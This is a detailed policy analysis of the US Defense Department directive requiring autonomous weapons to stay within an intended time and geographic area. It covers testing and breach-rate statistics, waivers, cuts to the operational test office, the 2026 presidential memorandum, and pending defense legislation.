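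**The weapon may be unable to stop in time.** A gliding bomb cannot circle while it waits for an operator's answer, and a diving drone may be unable to pull up in its last few seconds. A target driving at 40 kilometers an hour covers about 110 meters during a ten-second dive, which may be enough to take it over the boundary. Before diving, the drone therefore has to determine whether to attack, leaving a margin for the target's movement and the drone's position error. A commander can add a further margin by drawing the boundary well short of the nearest village.

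### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should start with the written requirement, then check how often testers ran the weapon all the way to its time or area limit. If a drone with a one-hour limit finds its target after five minutes, the test doesn't show what happens when the hour runs out.

The weapon has to perform against enemies who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures", a phrase the Department of Defense added in 2023. Tests of the time and area limits should therefore include jamming the drone near its boundary, feeding it a false position, and placing decoys just outside the permitted area to lure it across. A flight over a quiet test range with perfect satellite reception is not enough, though testers don't have to assume an enemy with unlimited powers.

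Testers should also try cutting the link before the drone finds a target, during its approach and while it is waiting for an answer. Restoring the link halfway through is a useful test too, because the drone might mistake an old message for a new extension. Ordinary crews should enter the limits in some of these tests, since the engineers who wrote the software are unlikely to make the mistakes a tired crew would.

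The reviewer also needs logs that record the limits, who entered them, the drone's estimated position and its possible error, the state of the link, and each decision. Testers need to compare the drone's log with an independent track, such as one from a radar on the test range. If spoofing has moved the drone's estimated position by three kilometers, the log will show it inside the box throughout, even if the drone has left it.

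Software changes require more testing. The directive refers to a system's "operating state", such as searching, attacking, waiting for an operator or returning home. A "state transition matrix" describes which states can follow which. A reviewer could check, for example, that a drone cannot go from "time expired" to "attacking" without passing through "extension received". An update meant to improve target recognition might accidentally allow that direct transition.

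The 2012 text required testing of every new operating state and a regression test, which reruns earlier tests to check whether a change has broken something. The 2023 text still requires testing of critical safety features after a change, but it leaves the choice of methods open. Scharre thought this flexibility was important because the technology changes quickly. The 2023 text also makes the testing of new operating states depend on directions from the Pentagon's operational test office, so the office's capacity now matters more.

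The Department of Defense has since issued more detailed guidance. Its *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) is a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, issued partly under the authority of Directive 3000.09. A guidebook (Department of Defense, 2025) covers testing autonomous systems during development and has a section on the directive.

### What 300 clean trials show

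With 95 percent confidence, 300 clean trials show only that the breach rate is below about 1 percent. If the drone broke its limits on exactly 1 percent of missions, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. A higher breach rate would make that chance smaller.

For other breach rates, the number of trials needed without a breach is roughly three divided by the rate. If even one breach occurs, considerably more trials are needed.

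| Breach rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no breach | Trials needed with one breach |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

A breach rate of 1 percent is not especially low, since it would mean about ten breaches in 1,000 missions that reached their limits. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes ten times as many trials as ruling out 1 percent. If each trial cost $50,000, an invented figure, the total cost would rise from about $15 million to about $150 million.

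The calculation also assumes that every trial tests the limit. If only one flight in five reaches its time or area limit, 300 flights contain 60 relevant trials, and 60 clean trials rule out only breach rates above about 5 percent. Testers might also want to fly by day and by night, with and without satellite jamming, and with the link working and cut. Dividing 300 flights among these eight combinations leaves 37 or 38 for each, and a clean record in one combination rules out only breach rates above about 8 percent for that combination. The most important combination is probably night flight with satellite signals jammed and the link cut.

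Code inspection and simulation can add to the evidence from flight tests. A timer is much simpler than software that recognizes radars, so engineers can check every path through its code. Simulations can run a mission thousands of times, and the directive calls for automated tools of this kind "whenever feasible". But simulations only include problems that somebody thought of. If the simulated drone never has a position error above 50 meters, a million simulated missions will not show what happens when the error is 500 meters.

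Strictly speaking, the 300 trials tested only the old software. Repeating them all would make no sense after an update that changed only the color of a menu, but they are weak evidence after one that changed navigation. A unit that rewrites its drones' software every few weeks cannot fly 300 new trials each time, so it would have to keep the code for the limits separate from the code it changes often and retest the connection between them.

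The directive doesn't set a maximum rate for breaches of time and area limits, but it has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Scharre thought this would help to answer how safe and reliable a weapon has to be. A threshold for breaches of time and area limits would make "sufficient confidence" much easier to check, because a reviewer could work out how many trials a program needed.

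### How much failure the directive accepts

The 2023 text defines failure broadly, as any real or perceived loss of intended function or any inability of the system "to perform as intended or designed". Possible causes include human error, communications problems, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield. A drone that crosses its boundary because of spoofing has therefore failed, and a drone that obeys a mistyped boundary very likely has too. A program manager cannot dismiss either case by blaming the enemy or the operator.

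The 2012 definition listed the same causes, but the 2023 text added a sentence that allows some risk, requiring programs only to reach "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

There is a good case for saying this openly, because every weapon fails sometimes and a drone that stopped at the slightest doubt would be useless. A commander might then use artillery instead, which could do more harm. Human Rights Watch objected that "never engaging targets" might be the right result for the kinds of weapon it wants banned.

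The more practical difficulty is that the directive does not specify who decides what risk is acceptable, or whether an important mission justifies a higher one. The words "while meeting mission objectives" suggest that an important mission can. If so, a drone that breaks its limits on 2 percent of missions might be acceptable for stopping an invasion but not for a routine patrol, even with the same software.

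The accepted risk is also the risk of unintended engagements, not of broken limits themselves. If a drone breaks its area limit on 5 percent of missions, and one breach in 50 leads to an attack on the wrong target, then breaches cause a wrong attack on one in 1,000 missions. A manager could accept that risk and leave the boundary unreliable.

A reviewer can find a decent answer to this in the text. "Minimize" appears in the requirement that weapons be robust, not in the time-and-area clause. The added sentence explains what minimizing failure means, so it does not directly lower the standard for staying within limits, which is "sufficient confidence". That standard is also vague, but it covers how likely the drone is to stay in its permitted area, not just how often it hits the wrong thing after leaving.

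### The operational test office

The services run most of the tests on their own weapons, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks that work. Under the directive, the office oversees standards for realistic testing and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. It also approves operational test plans for major programs and other programs on its oversight list, and judges whether weapons under its oversight have met the standards.

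The office is now much smaller. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop functions that the law did not require. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that he would cut it from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and end its contractor support. Hegseth argued that the office's redundant functions slowed weapons delivery, and he expected to save $300 million a year.

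The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results. The table combines figures from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) with budget figures from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Programs on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |
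| Budget | $336.1 million (enacted, fiscal 2026) | $112.4 million (requested, fiscal 2027) |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) lists 126 civilian posts before the cuts, 106 of them filled, while GAO's table lists 89. Both give 30 after the cuts. By January 2026 the space and cyber teams had regained most of their posts, but the land team had five of its original 19 and the air team six of 14. The land and air teams would presumably handle many armed drones and ground robots.

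The remaining staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that weapons might reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Breaking Defense noted that one of the gaps was in electronic warfare. That gap is a particular problem for checking time and area limits, because jamming and spoofing are among the most likely reasons for a drone to leave its permitted area or lose contact with its operator. The loss of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. But GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and the office was analyzing its workforce and workload in June 2026.

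Fast-moving programs get the least oversight. The Pentagon's "middle tier" route lets programs skip some of the usual acquisition steps. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs, but that its list included only 15 of roughly 110 in February 2026. The office's staff worried that the services might use this route to avoid testing. The directive's testing rules apply whichever route a weapon takes and whether or not the office oversees it. But if a weapon is not on the list, the service that wants it may be the only organization that checks whether it stops at its limits.

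Congress passed a defense law for fiscal 2026 that requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job, according to a letter that Senator Warren's office (2026) published in August. The letter argued that the department was not meeting this requirement. The later budget request for fiscal 2027 was two-thirds lower than the previous year's budget. A Senate draft bill would give the office more responsibility for autonomous weapons.

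Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the office removed all its public reports from its website. Senator Warren's office noted that these reports were unclassified and that the law requires an unclassified version for Congress. The reports were among the few places where the public could have learned that a weapon had trouble staying within its limits.

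## Waivers, revision and legislation

The time-and-area clause is internal policy, so the secretary or deputy secretary of defense can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A waiver for urgent military need lets a weapon skip senior review but, as written, leaves the clause in force. President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026. As of 6 December, there appeared to be no reliable public report that the department had issued it. Congress is considering bills that would turn parts of the directive into law, but it is unclear whether those parts would include the limits on time and area.

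### What a waiver removes

Any one of four officials can ask the deputy secretary for a waiver "in cases of urgent military need": the under secretaries for policy, for research and engineering, and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The directive limits the waiver to "the requirements in this section and Paragraph 1.2.c." That section sets out the senior review, and paragraph 1.2.c establishes which weapons need it. The time-and-area clause is in paragraph 1.2.a, so the waiver does not apply to it.

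If a war broke out and a service wanted to field the radar-hunting drone in three weeks, the deputy secretary could grant a waiver.

| Requirement | After the waiver |
|---|---|
| Three officials approve development and fielding | Removed |
| Officials verify that the design keeps the drone within its time and area | Removed |
| Testing, training and tactics give sufficient confidence that the drone will stay within its time and area | Remains |
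| The service conducts a legal review | Remains |
| Commanders use the drone consistently with its design and testing | Remains |
| Commanders follow the law of war and the rules of engagement | Remains |

If the drone cannot stay within a boundary, fielding it would still violate the policy. But no senior official would have to notice the violation, much as with a weapon that is exempt from review. The danger could be greater with a waiver, because most exempt autonomous weapons defend something under an operator's supervision, while a waiver could cover a drone that searches for targets unsupervised deep in enemy territory.

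The rush also weakens the remaining requirement. A service that flies ten trials a day for three weeks gets 210 trials. If every trial tests the limits and the drone never breaches them, the service can rule out only breach rates above about 1.4 percent. It would have no time to fix a fault and repeat the trials.

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the 2023 text, and her successors can sign a new one. A deputy secretary could therefore presumably also suspend the time-and-area clause for one weapon, whatever the waiver paragraph covers. The wording of that paragraph thus seems to restrain the services and the under secretaries more than the deputy secretary. It still has some value, because the deputy secretary would have to decide separately to suspend the clause, and officials who received an ordinary waiver could not assume that it also suspended the clause.

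The paragraph doesn't define urgent need, and it sets no maximum duration, so a waiver could outlast the emergency that justified it.

### How the 2012 waiver differed

Under the 2012 text, a waiver required a request from all three approving officials and could not remove the legal review. The 2023 text dropped both conditions.

The change in who can request a waiver is more important. Under the 2012 directive, an official who thought a drone was unsafe could refuse both to approve it and to join a waiver request. Under the 2023 text, the research chief can request a waiver even if the policy chief objects. The deputy secretary may well consult the others before deciding, but doesn't have to. The joint request had been the only check on a waiver apart from the deputy secretary's own judgment. A defender of the change could reply that collecting three signatures takes time in a crisis and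 that the final decision always belonged to the deputy secretary.

The loss of the exception for legal review has a limited effect. Another part of the 2023 text requires the services to ensure that lawyers review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they intend to buy or modify, and a waiver does not change that requirement. A waiver does remove senior officials' duty to verify, before fielding, that the lawyers have finished. This could indirectly affect limits on time and area, since a lawyer judging whether forces can use a drone lawfully has good reason to ask how far and how long it will search.

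### What the department must report to Congress

Congress has not taken control of the directive, but it has required the department to report on it.

| Event | What the defense committees receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| The department changes the directive | A description of the change and the reasons for it | Within 30 days |
| The deputy secretary grants a waiver | The rationale, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration | Within 30 days |
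| Officials approve or deploy lethal autonomous weapons | A report, which must now also cover legal reviews | Every year through 2029 |

The duty to report changes comes from the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024, the annual law that sets defense policy. The fiscal 2026 act added a duty to report waivers. AGORA, a database of AI laws, gives the text in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The duty covers waivers under Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive", so it would still apply if the department reissued the policy under a new number. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

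Waivers still have no time limit, but the department must now state how long it expects each one to last, which partly makes up for that. But the provision only requires the department to notify Congress and doesn't let Congress refuse a waiver. In the example above, the service could field its drone on day 21 and the committees might not hear of the waiver until day 30. The department also doesn't have to tell them how large an area the drone may search, though a committee could ask.

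Reports to Congress are useful partly because people do not always follow internal rules. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described an October report by a congressional watchdog on military AI projects, some of them for recognizing targets. Officials said that projects did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. Those guidelines are separate from the time-and-area clause, so this is not evidence that the clause was breached. But the directive also requires weapons to follow the department's AI principles, and the department polices its own compliance with both the guidelines and the directive.

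### The June 2026 order

President Trump ordered the update to the directive on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review of it every year after that.

The order names three aims. The directive should account for AI's "rapidly evolving capabilities", make sure that the military adopts AI deliberately and without bypassing the chain of command, and stay consistent with the memorandum's general policy on AI. That general policy has four headings:

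- adoption, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment";
- adaptation, meaning the use of commercial and open-source AI;
- assurance, meaning that AI should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and undergo rigorous testing;
- accountability, which leaves commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties.

The memorandum does not mention limits on time or area, what a weapon should do when it reaches a limit, waivers of the senior review, or the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The department could therefore keep the clause, strengthen it or delete it and still plausibly claim to have followed the order.

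Officials on both sides could use the stated aims to support their case. An official who wants faster fielding could call the senior review an unnecessary barrier, or treat a tested map boundary as a refinement that can wait. An official who wants to keep the clause could cite assurance. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's actions and their results, and to correct the system "as needed". Read strictly, this definition would require more than the clause does. The clause lets a drone continue until it reaches its limits after jamming cuts its link, even though nobody can then monitor or correct it. The words "as needed" probably allow for such a drone. But the case for limiting a weapon's time and area beforehand is stronger if commanders cannot correct it in flight.

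The White House also wants to ensure that no company can block the use of a military AI system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A drone manufacturer might violate that policy if it built in a fixed map limit and kept the only means of changing it. Letting the crew set the boundary would avoid this problem and also fit the directive better, since the clause depends on what commanders and operators intend.

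Annual reviews would be a large change from the ten-year cycle that produced the 2023 text. If a drone passed its first senior review in 2027 and was ready for fielding in 2031, officials could rewrite the rules several times in between. They could quickly fix gaps, such as the missing time-and-area criterion in the review before fielding. But developers would have less reason to pay for a precise boundary if next year's text might not require one.

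Nobody outside the government can sue to enforce the 90-day deadline under the memorandum, which expressly creates no enforceable rights.

### Whether the update exists

Apparently no reliable report of the update had appeared by 6 December, three months after the deadline, which suggests that the update was late but doesn't prove it. The department cleared the 2023 text for public release and announced it, but it could restrict the distribution of a new version. The president also ordered a classified annex to his memorandum, and outsiders would not know if that annex dealt with autonomous weapons. If the department did change the directive, it should have notified the defense committees within 30 days, but the law does not require anyone to publish the notice. It is therefore uncertain whether the 2023 wording still stands.

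Officials have said little about what they plan to change. In June, a Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

The official's statement doesn't accurately describe the 2023 text, which lets officials approve weapons that choose their own targets. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to launch the weapon. Nothing in the president's order suggests that the department will write a strict version of the statement into the update. If it did, the update would rule out most of what the directive now allows, and limits on unsupervised searching would matter much less.

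Small edits in the next version could matter a lot. Dropping "and geographic area" would again allow a drone to strike outside the intended area as long as it did so within the intended time. Changing "obtain" back to "seek" would let a jammed drone continue after an unanswered request for operator input. If the waiver paragraph named paragraph 1.2.a, a single decision could suspend the time-and-area clause along with the senior review.

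### Supporters and critics of the order

Supporters have mostly praised the order for updating old policies. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco welcomed the memorandum as a step toward modernizing defense and intelligence institutions. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that AI moves so fast that a policy can be outdated within six months.

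Advances in software since 2023 are a better argument for revising the directive's definitions and testing rules than for revising its time and area clause. The clause mentions no particular technology, and a limit of one hour and 100 square kilometers means the same thing whether a drone uses 2023 or 2026 software. Better software might justify a wider limit, but commanders can already choose one because the clause contains no numbers.

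Michael Horowitz, whose office wrote the 2023 text, made a similar point about the whole document, saying his team drafted it to adapt to new technology. He was not especially worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That trust is reasonable up to a point, since commanders have little use for a drone that strays and attacks the wrong target. But they may be less willing to give up a drone that usually works because its boundary fails on one mission in 50.

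Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, was much more concerned. In his letter of 12 June, he asked how the department would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host US forces. He also asked whether adversaries might cause such incidents to make a host country restrict American use of its bases or airspace. He requested answers by 26 June and had not received any when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter.

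His concern is a reason for the area limit besides protecting the people a drone might hit. Suppose a unit launches a drone from an allied country to search a valley just across the border. An enemy transmits false satellite signals, and the drone drifts ten kilometers the wrong way and attacks a truck on the ally's side. The ally might then close the base. A boundary drawn well back from the border, and a second means of navigation, would make such an attack much less likely. In his letter, Gallego only asked questions about an update that had not yet been released, so the letter does not show that the department planned to weaken either safeguard.

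Others want the definitions changed. Just Security argued for tightening the existing ones rather than overhauling them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposed a bigger change, treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

CSIS has a good reason for this, since a simple missile can carry out a choice that software elsewhere has made. But the clause would be hard to apply to such software. A drone might search one valley for an hour, while a targeting program might run all year and cover an entire theater of war. Limits that broad would be meaningless. The department would probably have to apply the limits to each strike the software proposes or starts, and the present wording does not explain how.

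### The counter-drone memo

While the update was pending, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed how the department approves weapons that shoot down drones. In a memo of 28 September, he told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). He also made a counter-drone task force the central store of hazard assessments and safety measures for weapon safety reviews, and ordered a single software approval process that is supposed to take days or weeks instead of months for tested systems.

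Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". Completed legal reviews now go to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. The new version also dropped a sentence about that deputy helping to coordinate "a fielding review". It is unclear whether that phrase referred to the senior review under Directive 3000.09.

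Neither article mentions the directive, and nothing they report changes who must approve an autonomous weapon or removes the time-and-area clause. Many counter-drone weapons would be exempt from senior review anyway, including some jammers and an operator-supervised gun that protects a staffed base from a swarm of attacking drones. An autonomous interceptor meant to stop a single drone that hovers over a base to take photographs might need senior review, because the drone's flight may not count as a "time-critical or saturation" attack.

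The clause applies in either case and could matter a great deal on a base inside the United States. An interceptor might chase a surveillance drone over the base fence toward a town. If the interceptor's permitted area ends at the fence, it must break off the chase or get an operator's input before continuing.

The memo is more likely to affect how carefully officials check such limits. An official who delays an interceptor for two weeks to test its boundary now has to record the delay as a risk. This may be sensible where drones threaten a base and the paperwork is slow, but it also gives the official a new reason to approve the interceptor without the test. That matters most for weapons that skip senior review.

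### The defense bills for fiscal 2027

Congress could write the limits into law, which would prevent the department from removing them by itself. Congress usually passes such measures through the annual defense authorization bill, which LawAI, a legal research institute, calls one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) by 18 votes to 9 in June 2026 and formally reported it on 15 June. The bill was the committee's first attempt to regulate military AI and autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Its main requirements, as the Arms Control Association described them, are that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that weapons let people supervise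 them, intervene and end their use of force. Weapons would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and records of how they selected targets. The bill would write the directive's existing review process into law and create a store of data on failures and near misses.

None of these accounts mentions a limit on time or area. Such a limit could still enter the law through the review process, because one of the directive's criteria requires a design that keeps the weapon within a timeframe and area. If the committee copied the criteria, the limit would become law for weapons that need senior review. If it instead required only that certain officials approve each weapon, the department could later change what those officials check.

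As quoted by the Arms Control Association, the bill would have the Pentagon's operational test office ensure that weapons function "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" and are robust enough to minimize failures. Like the directive's section on testing, these instructions don't mention finishing engagements within the intended time and area. The committee may have copied that section.

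Some of the committee's text came from the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill by Democratic Senator Mark Kelly. The bill contains no limit on time or area. It would require ways for people to intervene in or terminate a weapon's use of force, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design".

Kelly's bill and the clause differ most clearly when an enemy jams a drone. Under the bill, a person must be able to stop the drone, which usually requires a working link. Under the clause, the drone must stop itself at its limits unless it gets further input. The bill also calls for fail-safes that allow manual control of a jammed weapon, but an operator cannot steer a distant drone that receives no signal. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that manual control was not "appropriate" for that design, and the bill would then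 require little of a jammed drone.

Other parts of Kelly's bill would help enforce the clause. Before fielding a weapon that can select and attack targets without supervision, the department would need a certificate from the test office, based partly on trials with jamming, spoofing and lost communications. It would have to retest the weapon after any significant software update or change in its operating environment. Weapons would have to record operators' actions, presumably including the boundary an operator entered. The department would also have to log every case in which a weapon selected a target against the commander's intent, such as a radar outside its boundary, even if the weapon never attacked.

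O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Kelly's provision codifies Directive 3000.09 and would effectively override the president's order. This overstates the provision's effect on the time and area limits. A law requiring human judgment would stop the department from dropping that requirement, but the department could still delete the words "and geographic area" from the directive without obviously breaking the law. Kelly voted against the full defense bill, partly because of its cost.

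On 8 June, Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026). It would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so the range of weapons it covers is closer to the clause's.

The U.S. House of Representatives' own bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would require updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Requiring an update to a policy is weaker than requiring that part of it be kept, unless Congress also specifies what the new policy must contain.

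The House and Senate have to agree on one text before the president can sign it, and they do not seem to have finished by early December.

Congress could protect the limits by copying the clause's two sentences into the final bill. Commanders could still choose a time and an area for each mission, and the department would need a new law to remove the requirement that they choose both. But copying the clause word for word would also put its undefined terms into law. If "engagement" means only the final dive, a drone could search without limit and still comply, so Congress would need to add that an engagement includes the search for a target.
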